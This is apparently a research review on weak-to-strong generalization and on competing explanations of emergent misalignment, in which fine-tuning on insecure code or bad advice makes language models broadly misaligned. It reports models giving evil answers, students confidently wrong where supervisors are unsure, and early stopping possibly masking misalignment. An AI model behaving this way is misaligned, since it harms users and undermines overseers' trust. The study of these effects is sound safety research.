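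Goel and colleagues also compared the student with the strong ceiling. The student was right on 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, and on 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. The first figure fits the idea that training brings out knowledge the student already has. The second suggests that the student also learns something from its supervisor that correct labels alone didn't bring out. An account based only on prior salience would miss this, and a student that copied nothing from its supervisor would lose the benefit.

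### The confidence loss

If copying is the problem, training should make it easier for the student to disagree. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added does this by treating the student's own predictions as a second set of labels:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The student's prediction is $f(x)$, the supervisor's is $f_w(x)$, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding threshold $t$ adjusts so that half of each batch rounds to 0 and half to 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others, so the student first learns the task mainly from its supervisor.

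The loss is equivalent to training on a mixture of the supervisor's and the student's predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives a review a 30% chance of being favourable, and the student predicts that favourable is more likely, which counts as 1. If $\alpha$, the weight on the student's prediction, is 0.75, the target becomes $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$. Training then pushes the student further towards its own answer, whereas plain fine-tuning would push it towards 0.3.

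The confidence loss raised median PGR to nearly 80% for the widest gap. It also made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on a two-way task means that the student corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. The loss reduced overfitting too. For large gaps, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

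This doesn't settle whether the gain comes from copying less or from relying more on what the student already knows, because the confidence loss does both. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers added random noise to the weak labels. Students reproduced those labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate, so making the supervisor harder to copy wasn't enough in that case. For the confidence loss to help, the student must also favor the correct answer on many of the examples its supervisor got wrong, because the loss reinforces the student's mistakes as readily as its corrections.

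### A proof that disagreement can equal improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They call this disagreement misfit. Their theorem concerns tasks with numerical answers and measures the distance between two functions by their average squared difference:

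$$d(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

Let $f$ be the correct function, $w$ the supervisor's function, and $V$ the set of functions the student can learn. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student learns $s$, the function in $V$ closest to $w$. The theorem assumes that $f$ is in $V$ and that $V$ is convex, meaning any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$.

The proof considers a small step from the student towards the truth. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the function $s+t(f-s)$ is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so it is in $V$. It can't be closer to $w$ than $s$ is:

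$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s+t(f-s)-w)^2\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling the common term and dividing by $t$ gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(s-w)\big]+t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

As $t$ shrinks to zero, only the first term remains, so it can't be negative. Writing the supervisor's error $f-w$ as $(f-s)+(s-w)$ and squaring then gives

$$d(w,f)=d(s,f)+d(s,w)+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(s-w)\big]\ \ge\ d(s,f)+d(s,w)$$

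The supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus their disagreement. If the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the disagreement is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25.

The disagreement here is the part of the supervisor's function that the student can't express, which remains after the student has fitted the weak labels as closely as it can. If the student can express the whole function, then $s$ equals $w$ and there is no gain, as in the probe experiment where the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly.

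The set $V$ is convex when training adjusts only a linear output layer on top of a frozen representation. The student can then also move away from $f$ in a straight line without leaving $V$, so the last term is zero and the gain equals the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues found roughly this equality on artificial data and on three datasets of molecular properties. Fine-tuning all of a network's weights generally doesn't give a convex set, though some of their experiments suggest the same pattern holds approximately.

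The assumption that $f$ is in $V$ matters just as much. When the better model supervised the worse one, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain, so the amount of disagreement isn't enough to determine which model is right. With a frozen representation and a linear output layer, the assumption means that a linear probe could read the correct answer from the student's activations. The task is salient in that sense, and the theorem combines this salience with mistakes that the student can't express.

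The bound is less exact when the student can only approximate $f$ or has limited data. On one of the molecular datasets, the best student's error was about 1.07, while the supervisor's error minus the disagreement was about 0.90. Even so, the student with the smallest such difference was the best of the eight.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, so it also covers classification. When the student's set of functions isn't convex, the paper gives a similar bound for weighted averages of $k$ strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

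Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version for another measure of disagreement, the KL divergence, under an added assumption about the models' confidence. For classification they also derive a limit in the other direction. The student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement $D$:

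$$\lvert\text{student's error}-\text{supervisor's error}\rvert\ \le\ C\sqrt{D}$$

Training on weak labels reduces $D$, so the training objective itself limits how much the student can gain.

### Fitting every weak label and still improving

A student can outperform its supervisor even when it could represent the supervisor exactly and fits every weak label, if there are few enough labels. This is a case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still does well on new examples. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved this result for linear classifiers with many more features than training examples.

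With so many features, countless classifiers fit the weak labels perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest weights. The student's representation has more variance along a small group of directions, including the one that determines the correct answer. A small weight on a high-variance direction has a large effect on the output, so the student can capture the consistent part of the labels without large weights. It fits the remaining mistakes with tiny weights on a huge number of other directions, and the effects of those weights largely cancel out on a new example.

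The student's accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the true signal that survives training to everything else in the student's output. A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of about 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. As the problem grows, the theorem identifies two phases. With enough weak labels, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the student approaches perfect accuracy. With too few, $\lambda$ shrinks to zero and the student is reduced to random guessing. Remarkably, the supervisor's own accuracy can approach 50% in both phases.

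The successful phase depends on how strongly the student's representation favours the true direction, which is close to a mathematical definition of salience. The weak labels still contribute something, because standard methods for finding high-variance directions can't recover the favoured group from the unlabelled inputs in this setting. In simulations with a supervisor trained on only 50 examples, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels, without the sharp jump that occurs in the limit.

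Wu and Sahai also expect, but haven't proved, a third phase in which the student imitates its supervisor. If the student's representation moderately favours the direction behind the supervisor's mistakes, the student could eventually learn that direction too, given enough weak labels. This suggests that the outcome depends on how strongly its representation favours the truth compared with the supervisor's mistakes.

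*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a simpler example. One feature in the supervisor's representation mixes the correct label with noise, and the corresponding feature in the student's representation is the correct label itself. The supervisor's error is about 0.4 and the student's is about its square, 0.16, even though the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly. Oliveira and Paquette found the same squaring of the error for random networks, but their result depended on when training stopped, while this one depends on the student having a clean feature from the start.

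### Bias, variance and confident mistakes

Statisticians divide a model's error into variance, which changes when the model trains on a different sample, and bias, which persists. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in a linear model of knowledge transfer, the student can filter out the supervisor's variance along minor directions. But if the supervisor's features leave out part of the answer, this limits how well the student can perform, even if the student could have learned that part from correct labels.

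Students can sometimes correct a supervisor's bias, though. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall faster with more data than its supervisor's, whether bias or variance dominates. In some cases the student improves at the best possible rate while the supervisor doesn't improve at all. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes earlier theory as showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction, and proposes using the supervisor's internal activations to decide which labels to trust.

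A student can also add mistakes of its own. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, April 2026) studied students that are confidently wrong where their supervisors are uncertain. It used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies. Each supervisor and each student learned either by supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which gave four combinations on each dataset.

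Each model's confidence in the preferred reply runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. The researchers calculated the share of the student's mistakes on which its confidence was below 0.25 while the supervisor's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it measures only confidence, not intent to deceive. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, and was highest on one dataset when both models were trained with reinforcement learning.

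Across the eight settings, this share correlated at 0.93 with the variance of the student's confidence, and at 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Variance here means how much the student's confidence varies between replies, not between training samples. Part of the correlation is probably built into the measure, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. The standard deviation of the student's confidence was about 0.12 in the setting with the lowest share and about 0.30 in the setting with the highest.

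Variance wasn't the whole explanation either. On the second dataset, the share was 16.2% when the supervisor was trained by supervised fine-tuning and 7.3% when it was trained by reinforcement learning, even though the student's confidence varied more in the second case. The student was trained by reinforcement learning both times. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's training affects where blind spots occur, but they describe the analysis as exploratory.

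They also prove a bound that makes no assumption about convexity or about what the student can represent. If $R_w$ is the supervisor's squared error and $M$ is the disagreement, the student's error is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{R_w}+\sqrt{M}\right)^2$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the student's disagreement with it is 0.01, this bound allows a student error as high as 0.09. Under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, the student's error would be at most 0.03. Failing to copy the supervisor therefore helps only when something else moves the student towards the right answer.

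### Whether error structure competes with salience

The controlled label experiments are the best reason to treat error structure as a separate cause. Burns and colleagues held the student, the task and the label accuracy constant, and the gain still depended on which labels were wrong. The salience of the correct concept cannot explain that on its own.

But the structure of the supervisor's errors doesn't explain everything by itself, because how easily a student can copy a mistake also depends on the student. In the checkpoint experiments by Yao and colleagues, the students all had the same supervisor, but only those from later in pretraining outperformed it, so the difference must come from the students. The task may have become more salient to them, or the supervisor's mistakes may have become harder for them to copy. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

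Salience might even explain why students resist copying mistakes. If the correct concept is much easier to learn than the pattern of mistakes, the student will learn the concept first. Larger students may copy fewer mistakes because they represent the task better. On this reading, error structure completes the salience explanation, and copying depends on how salient the task is relative to the mistakes. Burns and colleagues raise the related concern that future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, which could make human supervisors easier to imitate than small language models are.

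Alternatively, students may fail to copy mistakes simply because the mistakes are irregular or because there is too little training data to reveal their pattern. If so, the salience of the correct concept would make little difference when the mistakes are equally hard to copy.

To test these readings, researchers need to measure how easily the student could copy the supervisor's mistakes before weak-to-strong training begins. Calling mistakes hard to copy because the student didn't copy them would be circular. Researchers could train a probe on the student's activations to predict which examples the supervisor gets wrong. A second probe, trained on correct labels, would measure how well the activations predict the right answers.

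Researchers could then make the task more salient to the student, for instance by training it further on unlabelled text, and check that the supervisor's mistakes were still as predictable. If the student copied fewer mistakes after the same training on weak labels, that would support the view that salience protects against copying. If it copied just as many, the structure of the errors would look more like an independent cause of copying.

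The opposite test would use a task that the student represents poorly. With randomly flipped labels, the error-structure explanation predicts that the student will still outperform the labels if it has enough examples, while the salience explanation predicts little or no gain. Random-feature networks can achieve a gain without a pretrained concept, but they are far simpler than language models. Burns and colleagues' random-flip experiments don't provide this test because they used standard language tasks that the students probably already represented well.

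## Emergent misalignment as underfitting

According to the underfitting explanation, fine-tuning on insecure code stops before the model has learned the details of the training examples. The model learns something closer to "give bad answers" than to "put security holes in code". Unlike the explanation based on persona directions, this one doesn't require the model's character to change.

Peter Johnson (2025) made the argument in a comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post that introduced new datasets for producing misaligned models.

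### The argument and its predictions

Johnson starts from the premise that fine-tuning underfits. An underfit model generalizes, and it has to generalize further when a prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

The next premise is that each training example moves the model towards every answer that resembles it, in proportion to the resemblance. Resemblance here depends on the concepts the model learned, mostly in pretraining.

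The last premise explains why misalignment would spread more easily than other features of the examples. During post-training, developers train chat models to prefer aligned answers on all subjects at once. Johnson thinks this merges many moral distinctions into one, so a little training can push the model against all of them together. Pretraining may also contribute, because people have written about many kinds of bad AI behaviour as if they were the same thing.

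Suppose one of the training examples is an insecure Python function for logging users in. On this account, its effect on other requests would look roughly like this:

| New request | Shift towards a misaligned answer |
| --- | --- |
| Another Python login function | Large |
| A Python function for something else | Smaller |
| A written question about logins | Smaller still |
| A question about a relationship | Slight |

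Even a slight shift could become visible over thousands of examples. Johnson estimates that when the fine-tuned model is asked questions unrelated to code, it answers with aligned text about 61% of the time, incoherent text 33%, misaligned text 5% and misaligned code 1%.

The results in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* fit this pattern. Models trained on its bad-advice datasets were misaligned up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work, and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 69%. Johnson attributes the difference to bad medical advice being much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is. On this view, any concept a model has learned could spread in the same way, not just misalignment.

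Johnson also published several predictions:

- Misalignment sets in suddenly only in models that have had post-training, and not in base models.
- Base models start giving misaligned answers after many fewer training steps, perhaps with a slower rise, if both kinds of model end up at the same rate.
- Mixing supervised examples with reinforcement learning during post-training makes misalignment spread more easily from code to advice. Dividing the reinforcement learning into blocks by concept might largely prevent the spread.
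- Training on bad answers to harmless questions does little to make a model comply with harmful requests.

Johnson bases the last prediction on the idea that the very start of a model's answer determines whether it refuses, so a tendency to give bad answers has little chance to take effect. Johnson makes an exception for models that reason before refusing or explain themselves first.

### Resemblance to the training data

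Li and colleagues tested the resemblance premise with a measure taken before any fine-tuning on bad data. They ran the original chat model on the training prompts and on a set of evaluation prompts, and recorded its activations in a middle layer. The distance of an evaluation prompt $x$ from the training data was

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and $\mu$ is the average activation for the training prompts.

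From 2,000 prompts in real chatbot conversations, the researchers kept 822 on which a small model gave a clearly harmful answer when instructed to be evil. They fine-tuned all the weights of six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. GPT-5.4 then rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

In all 12 settings, answers were less evil on prompts further from the training data. The rank correlation averaged -0.73, compared with -0.07 for the original models. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each setting. But the trend appeared across many layers.

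A possible confounder is open-endedness, or how much room a prompt leaves for a coherent harmful answer. A request for advice leaves more room than a request to translate a sentence. Askin and colleagues found that more open-ended prompts had higher misalignment rates. In the three advice datasets, these prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the trend could come from open-endedness. This is less of a concern for the insecure-code results, because distance from that dataset had no strong negative correlation with open-endedness.

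Li and colleagues used the same measure to compare fine-tuning with prompting. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged -0.75 on the full set of 2,000 prompts. The correlation averaged -0.08 when they instead told the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when they put eight evil answers in the prompt. They therefore reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the models to an evil persona.

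The models behind these averages differed widely. With the evil instruction, the correlation was -0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, but +0.69 for Gemma. The result also does not rule out a weaker persona explanation, in which fine-tuning brings out the persona more strongly on familiar kinds of prompts.

Changing the training data gives a more direct test. Li and colleagues rewrote insecure code as advice, and rewrote advice as code while keeping its content. In one dataset, for example, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, and in the code version it provides a function called `preferred_music_style()` that returns the same statement. Training on the code format produced less misalignment than training on the advice format, with an average difference of 52.5%. This fits the resemblance premise, because the evaluation questions look more like requests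 for advice than requests for code.

Askin and colleagues could vary the similarity of subjects and the similarity of tasks separately in their artificial language. Misalignment spread further as either kind of similarity increased, and task similarity had the larger effect. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a toy model.

Resemblance to the training data doesn't fully explain the spread. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard evaluation questions, which barely changed their meaning. Across versions of the same question, the evil score varied by an average of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between -0.12 and -0.06. It predicted them little better when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

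They had more success with a direction $v$ fitted to the misaligned model's own scores on the 822 prompts. The predictor was

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}v$$

where $x$ is now the original model's average activation over the response, and $\mu$ is the corresponding average for the training data. Its correlations with the changes ranged from 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting $v$ requires answers from a model that is already misaligned, so this isn't a forecast made before training.

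The effect of retraining on good answers is also hard to explain this way. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any single combination of task and subject restored alignment across all the tasks. If the effect of good answers also spread in proportion to similarity, they should have helped most on similar tasks. But misalignment usually fell to nearly zero on every task, so any such difference may have been too small to detect.

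In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning to predict alignment scores for individual questions after it. They projected each evaluation prompt's activation onto 150 random directions and fitted a sparse linear model to the squared projections. On held-out questions, this explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The method worked with activations from both the base model and the original chat model.

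This shows that the uneven spread is partly predictable, but not that resemblance causes it. The predictor had no access to the training prompts, so it could have relied on other properties of the evaluation prompts, such as how easily they can be answered harmfully.

A separate analysis did compare the two sets of prompts. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of an evaluation prompt's activation $a$ lay along the main directions of variation among the training prompts:

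$$\frac{\lVert V^{\top}(a-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

Here the columns of $V$ are the 128 main directions and $\mu$ is the average training activation. Prompts with a higher value had internal changes more similar to those of the training prompts. In the middle layer, a curve fitted to this relationship explained about 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. So resemblance helps predict how a prompt's representation changes, but the analysis doesn't link that change to harmful answers.

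### Whether post-training makes misalignment easy to learn

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best available test of the post-training premise, because their 12 open models include four base models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, usually twice with different random seeds. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

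The results give mixed support to Johnson's premise. The two models with a significant effect in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were both post-trained. The average difference for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.7 points, compared with 1.8 for its base version, which also fits the premise. But among models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, only two showed a significant effect in either run, and both were base models. Their closest post-trained versions showed no significant effect in either run.

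Models that started out more aligned lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, with a correlation of -0.60 between initial score and change. This seems to support the premise, but initial alignment didn't predict how much more alignment models lost from insecure code than from secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that highly aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

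They also recorded the last checkpoint at which a model showed no significant misalignment, which gives a rough test of the prediction that base models become misaligned sooner:

| Training data and model | Base version | Post-trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 36 | Step 8 |
| Medical, DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | Step 3 |
| Medical, Qwen3-30B | Step 1 | Step 4 |
| Medical, Llama 70B | Step 2 | Step 4 |
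| Medical, Llama 8B | Step 4 | Step 2 |

The base version became misaligned sooner in three of the four medical comparisons, but much later in the only comparison available for code. The two Llama 70B versions also come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3. Johnson's prediction requires comparing models with matching final misalignment rates, which none of these comparisons does. A statistical cutoff also detects misalignment later in models whose answers vary more. In one run, for example, a difference of 1.34 points in the DeepSeek base model wasn't significant, while a difference of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was.

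The evidence on sudden onset is more limited. In one run, the post-trained DeepSeek model stayed aligned until step 8 and then deteriorated sharply. In one run of the base version, truthfulness fell steadily as the model learned to write insecure code, the gradual pattern Johnson expected. But truthfulness is a different measure from alignment, and in the other base run it did not decline significantly until after step 20.

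Results from the one model tested support the prediction about refusals. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% both before fine-tuning and after training on secure code. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction about mixing different kinds of post-training.

Another difficulty is that "misaligned" may not be a single feature. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from several versions of Olmo. The directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of -0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results count equally against a single persona direction that works for every dataset and against the idea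 that post-training leaves one general alignment feature that any bad data can reverse.

### Late misalignment and the closeness of fit

Schreiber and Goldstein trained models to write insecure code in a single pass through 5,400 examples, or about 40 steps, and saved checkpoints along the way. At the last checkpoint before significant misalignment, the models had made on average 93% of their total progress in learning to write insecure code. If a model misbehaves broadly because it has learned only a coarse pattern, one might instead expect broad misalignment to appear early, before the model has mastered the narrow task.

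The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that stopping early can prevent it. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, an aligned checkpoint retained at least 90% of the narrow skill. In the other two, it retained 75% and 87%. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. This eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

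Early stopping may sometimes hide misalignment instead of preventing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein told the models to be malicious or evil, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers nearly as often as the fully trained version. The early-stopped DeepSeek model's rate was closer to that of its secure-code version.

A high task score doesn't show that a model fits its training examples closely, so late misalignment doesn't necessarily contradict the underfitting explanation. The score measures how readily the model writes insecure code. A model can do this reliably while assigning a low probability to the particular code in its training examples, each of which it has seen only once. The 93% is also relative to the score at the end of the run, so 100% means only that the model has reached that score, however loosely it fits the data.

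The resemblance premise can also explain the delay. If each example changes coding answers a lot and unrelated answers slightly, the coding score will reach its maximum first. With further training, the slight changes to unrelated answers add up until they become detectable.

If emergent misalignment is a form of underfitting, it should appear sooner when the training data are closer to the evaluation questions, and it did. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned on the sentence-completion test, which includes questions about harm and human safety. Eleven of them had an aligned checkpoint, and their last aligned checkpoints came within the first four steps, compared with steps 8 to 36 for code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that these checkpoints came at 38.6% of training progress on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 93% for code, because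 it measures progress by the fall in training loss instead of the task score, but the step counts support the prediction.

Training loss is a better measure of fit. Zhang and colleagues found that, across several models and datasets, lower loss on the narrow training data generally went with more harmful answers elsewhere. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that both fit the data better and was better aligned than another run.

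They found no run with both lower loss and substantially better alignment. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the largest gain in alignment for a run with lower loss was 1.5 points out of 100. On 200 general questions, it was about 4 points. It reached 16 points on the 24 standard questions and their variants, but the researchers attribute this to the small number of questions. They acknowledge that the schedules may all have led to essentially the same solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a narrower solution is impossible.

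These results count against a simple version of the underfitting explanation, because closer fits came with more misalignment within the range tested. They don't rule out that this trend reverses later, when the model starts to learn the details of individual examples.

The effect of model size is also a problem for the underfitting explanation. Larger models usually fit the same data more closely, so if poor fit caused the misalignment to spread, they should be less affected. Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite. Model size correlated with the severity of misalignment at 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on medical advice.

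The code figure comes from 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size the researchers had to estimate. They warn that a few very large models, or differences between model families, could explain it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits the pattern, since alignment fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but it tested no small models. The effect doesn't strictly require a large model, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in one with half a billion parameters.

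A defender of Johnson's argument could reply that larger models learn more abstract concepts, under which insecure code and bad advice are more alike. That would preserve the resemblance premise, but the size effect would then come from the model's concepts, not from how poorly it fits the data.

### Whether more training would narrow the spread

Johnson argues that misalignment follows resemblance, but doesn't explicitly make the separate claim that more training on the same examples would narrow it. But if underfitting is the cause, a close enough fit should reduce misalignment on distant prompts while preserving the narrow behaviour.

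The training loss depends only on the training examples, so a model could reproduce every insecure program exactly and still give bad advice about relationships.

The available experiments don't show any narrowing. Li and colleagues trained some of their models for three passes through the data, and those models were still misaligned on other subjects. The six reported training losses were between 0.91 and 1.10, which corresponds to a typical probability of 33% to 40% for each correct token. These models were far from an exact fit, so they don't show what would happen with one.

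Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return with extra passes, but this isn't a clean test of longer training either, because their blocking penalty may have affected how the model learned. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports a drift from the narrow solution back to the general one, which is stronger evidence against narrowing.

Researchers could test the claim directly by training a model until it nearly reproduces its examples, measuring misalignment throughout training on prompts at different distances from those examples. If underfitting is the cause, the model should recover first on distant prompts while continuing to write insecure code. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

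Adding different examples does narrow the spread of misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions only 0.1% of the time. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, a substantial share of its answers to two of the questions were again misaligned. The good examples confined most of the misalignment to prompts that resembled the original training data.

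## Emergent misalignment as a product of restricted weight updates

According to the underfitting explanation, emergent misalignment comes from how loosely a model fits its training examples. Another explanation is that it comes from the restricted weight updates of LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in many experiments on open models.

Cundy proposed this hypothesis in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published in June 2025 at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Cundy argues that LoRA has limited ability to create task-specific features, so it amplifies high-level features the model already has, including a misaligned persona that prefers insecure code. Cundy calls this "method-acting". Misalignment would then be how the model learns its task, rather than a side effect of learning it.

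### How rank restricts an update

For an input $x$ to a layer, a LoRA update of rank $r$ adds

$$\Delta W\,x=\gamma A(Bx)$$

to the output, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The matrix $B$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $A$ uses those numbers to mix $r$ directions. The rank therefore limits which properties of the input the update can respond to, as well as the directions in which it can push the output.

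Activations in Qwen2.5-32B have 5,120 dimensions. A square weight matrix of that width holds about 26.2 million numbers, while a rank-$r$ update to it has $10{,}240\,r$:

| Update | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank 1 | 10,240 | 0.04% |
| Rank 2 | 20,480 | 0.08% |
| Rank 48 | 491,520 | 1.9% |
| Rank 512 | 5,242,880 | 20% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26,214,400 | 100% |

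A higher rank helps a model fit its data. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 ordinary instructions ended with a training loss of 1.13 at rank 4 and 0.99 at rank 32.

But rank limits the number of directions in an update, not the number of subjects it affects. Even a rank-1 update could affect only coding, if the one property that $B$ detects were present in coding requests and absent everywhere else. So the hypothesis also has to assume that no small set of directions produces insecure code without also producing malice.

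A higher rank may also add less freedom than the parameter count suggests. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that trained LoRA adapters add to a model's activations on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. The 40 vectors almost always lay along nearly the same line. Those adapters were trained on other tasks, so the result may not hold for insecure code.

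### The test at 18 ranks

Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks. With a very low rank, the model couldn't learn anything new. With a very high rank, training would approach full fine-tuning, and the model would learn the task directly.

To test this, Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose. Average misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

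The evidence is weak, though, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned. Most of the effect came from two questions, one asking what the model would wish for and the other asking how to make a quick buck. Most of the other questions produced little or no misalignment at any rank. A question about gender roles and another from a user who has had enough of their husband followed different patterns.

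Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks. If restriction were the only cause and high-rank LoRA were close to full fine-tuning, misalignment should have disappeared there, but high-rank LoRA may not be that close. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. For a typical rank of 32, that would be 320 to 3,200, so even rank 512 could be a substantial restriction.

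The fall after the peak has other possible causes. To save memory, Cundy switched to 4-bit numerical precision above rank 192, which affected five of the 18 ranks. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post, describes an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment in the same model at rank 32 with 4-bit precision. The model collapsed into answering with code and did not become emergently misaligned. This is only one attempt, but lower precision might reduce the measured rate. Only the results from rank 64 to rank 192 can show a fall that the switch doesn't explain.

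Code answers make the results harder to interpret at normal precision too. Models with a lower loss answered ordinary questions with code more often, and the judge usually rated those answers as incoherent. Since only coherent answers could count as misaligned, the high-rank models may look better aligned partly because they answered in code more often.

### What separates the hypothesis from salience

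Cundy's hypothesis and the salience explanation both rely on a persona that the model already has, but Cundy's also requires weight updates to be restricted. If Cundy is right, a model that is free to change all its weights should learn only the narrow skill, whereas if salience is enough, it should still become broadly misaligned.

The results that bear on this come from experiments that tighten the restriction, loosen it or remove it.

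### From rank 1 to full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code at four ranks:

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column leaves out answers written as code, so a shift towards code can't explain the decline. But each row comes from a single training run, and rank 32 averaged 3.4% over several runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

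Both experiments found less misalignment at high ranks, but their results differ at low ranks. Cundy expected and found little misalignment at the lowest ranks, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. Drake and Eberstadt's result fits the central idea better than Cundy's does, because misalignment rose each time the restriction was tightened. It also counts against the assumption that a very low-rank update is too weak to change the model's character. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier, which had a 17% misalignment rate with one rank-1 adapter, is further evidence against that assumption.

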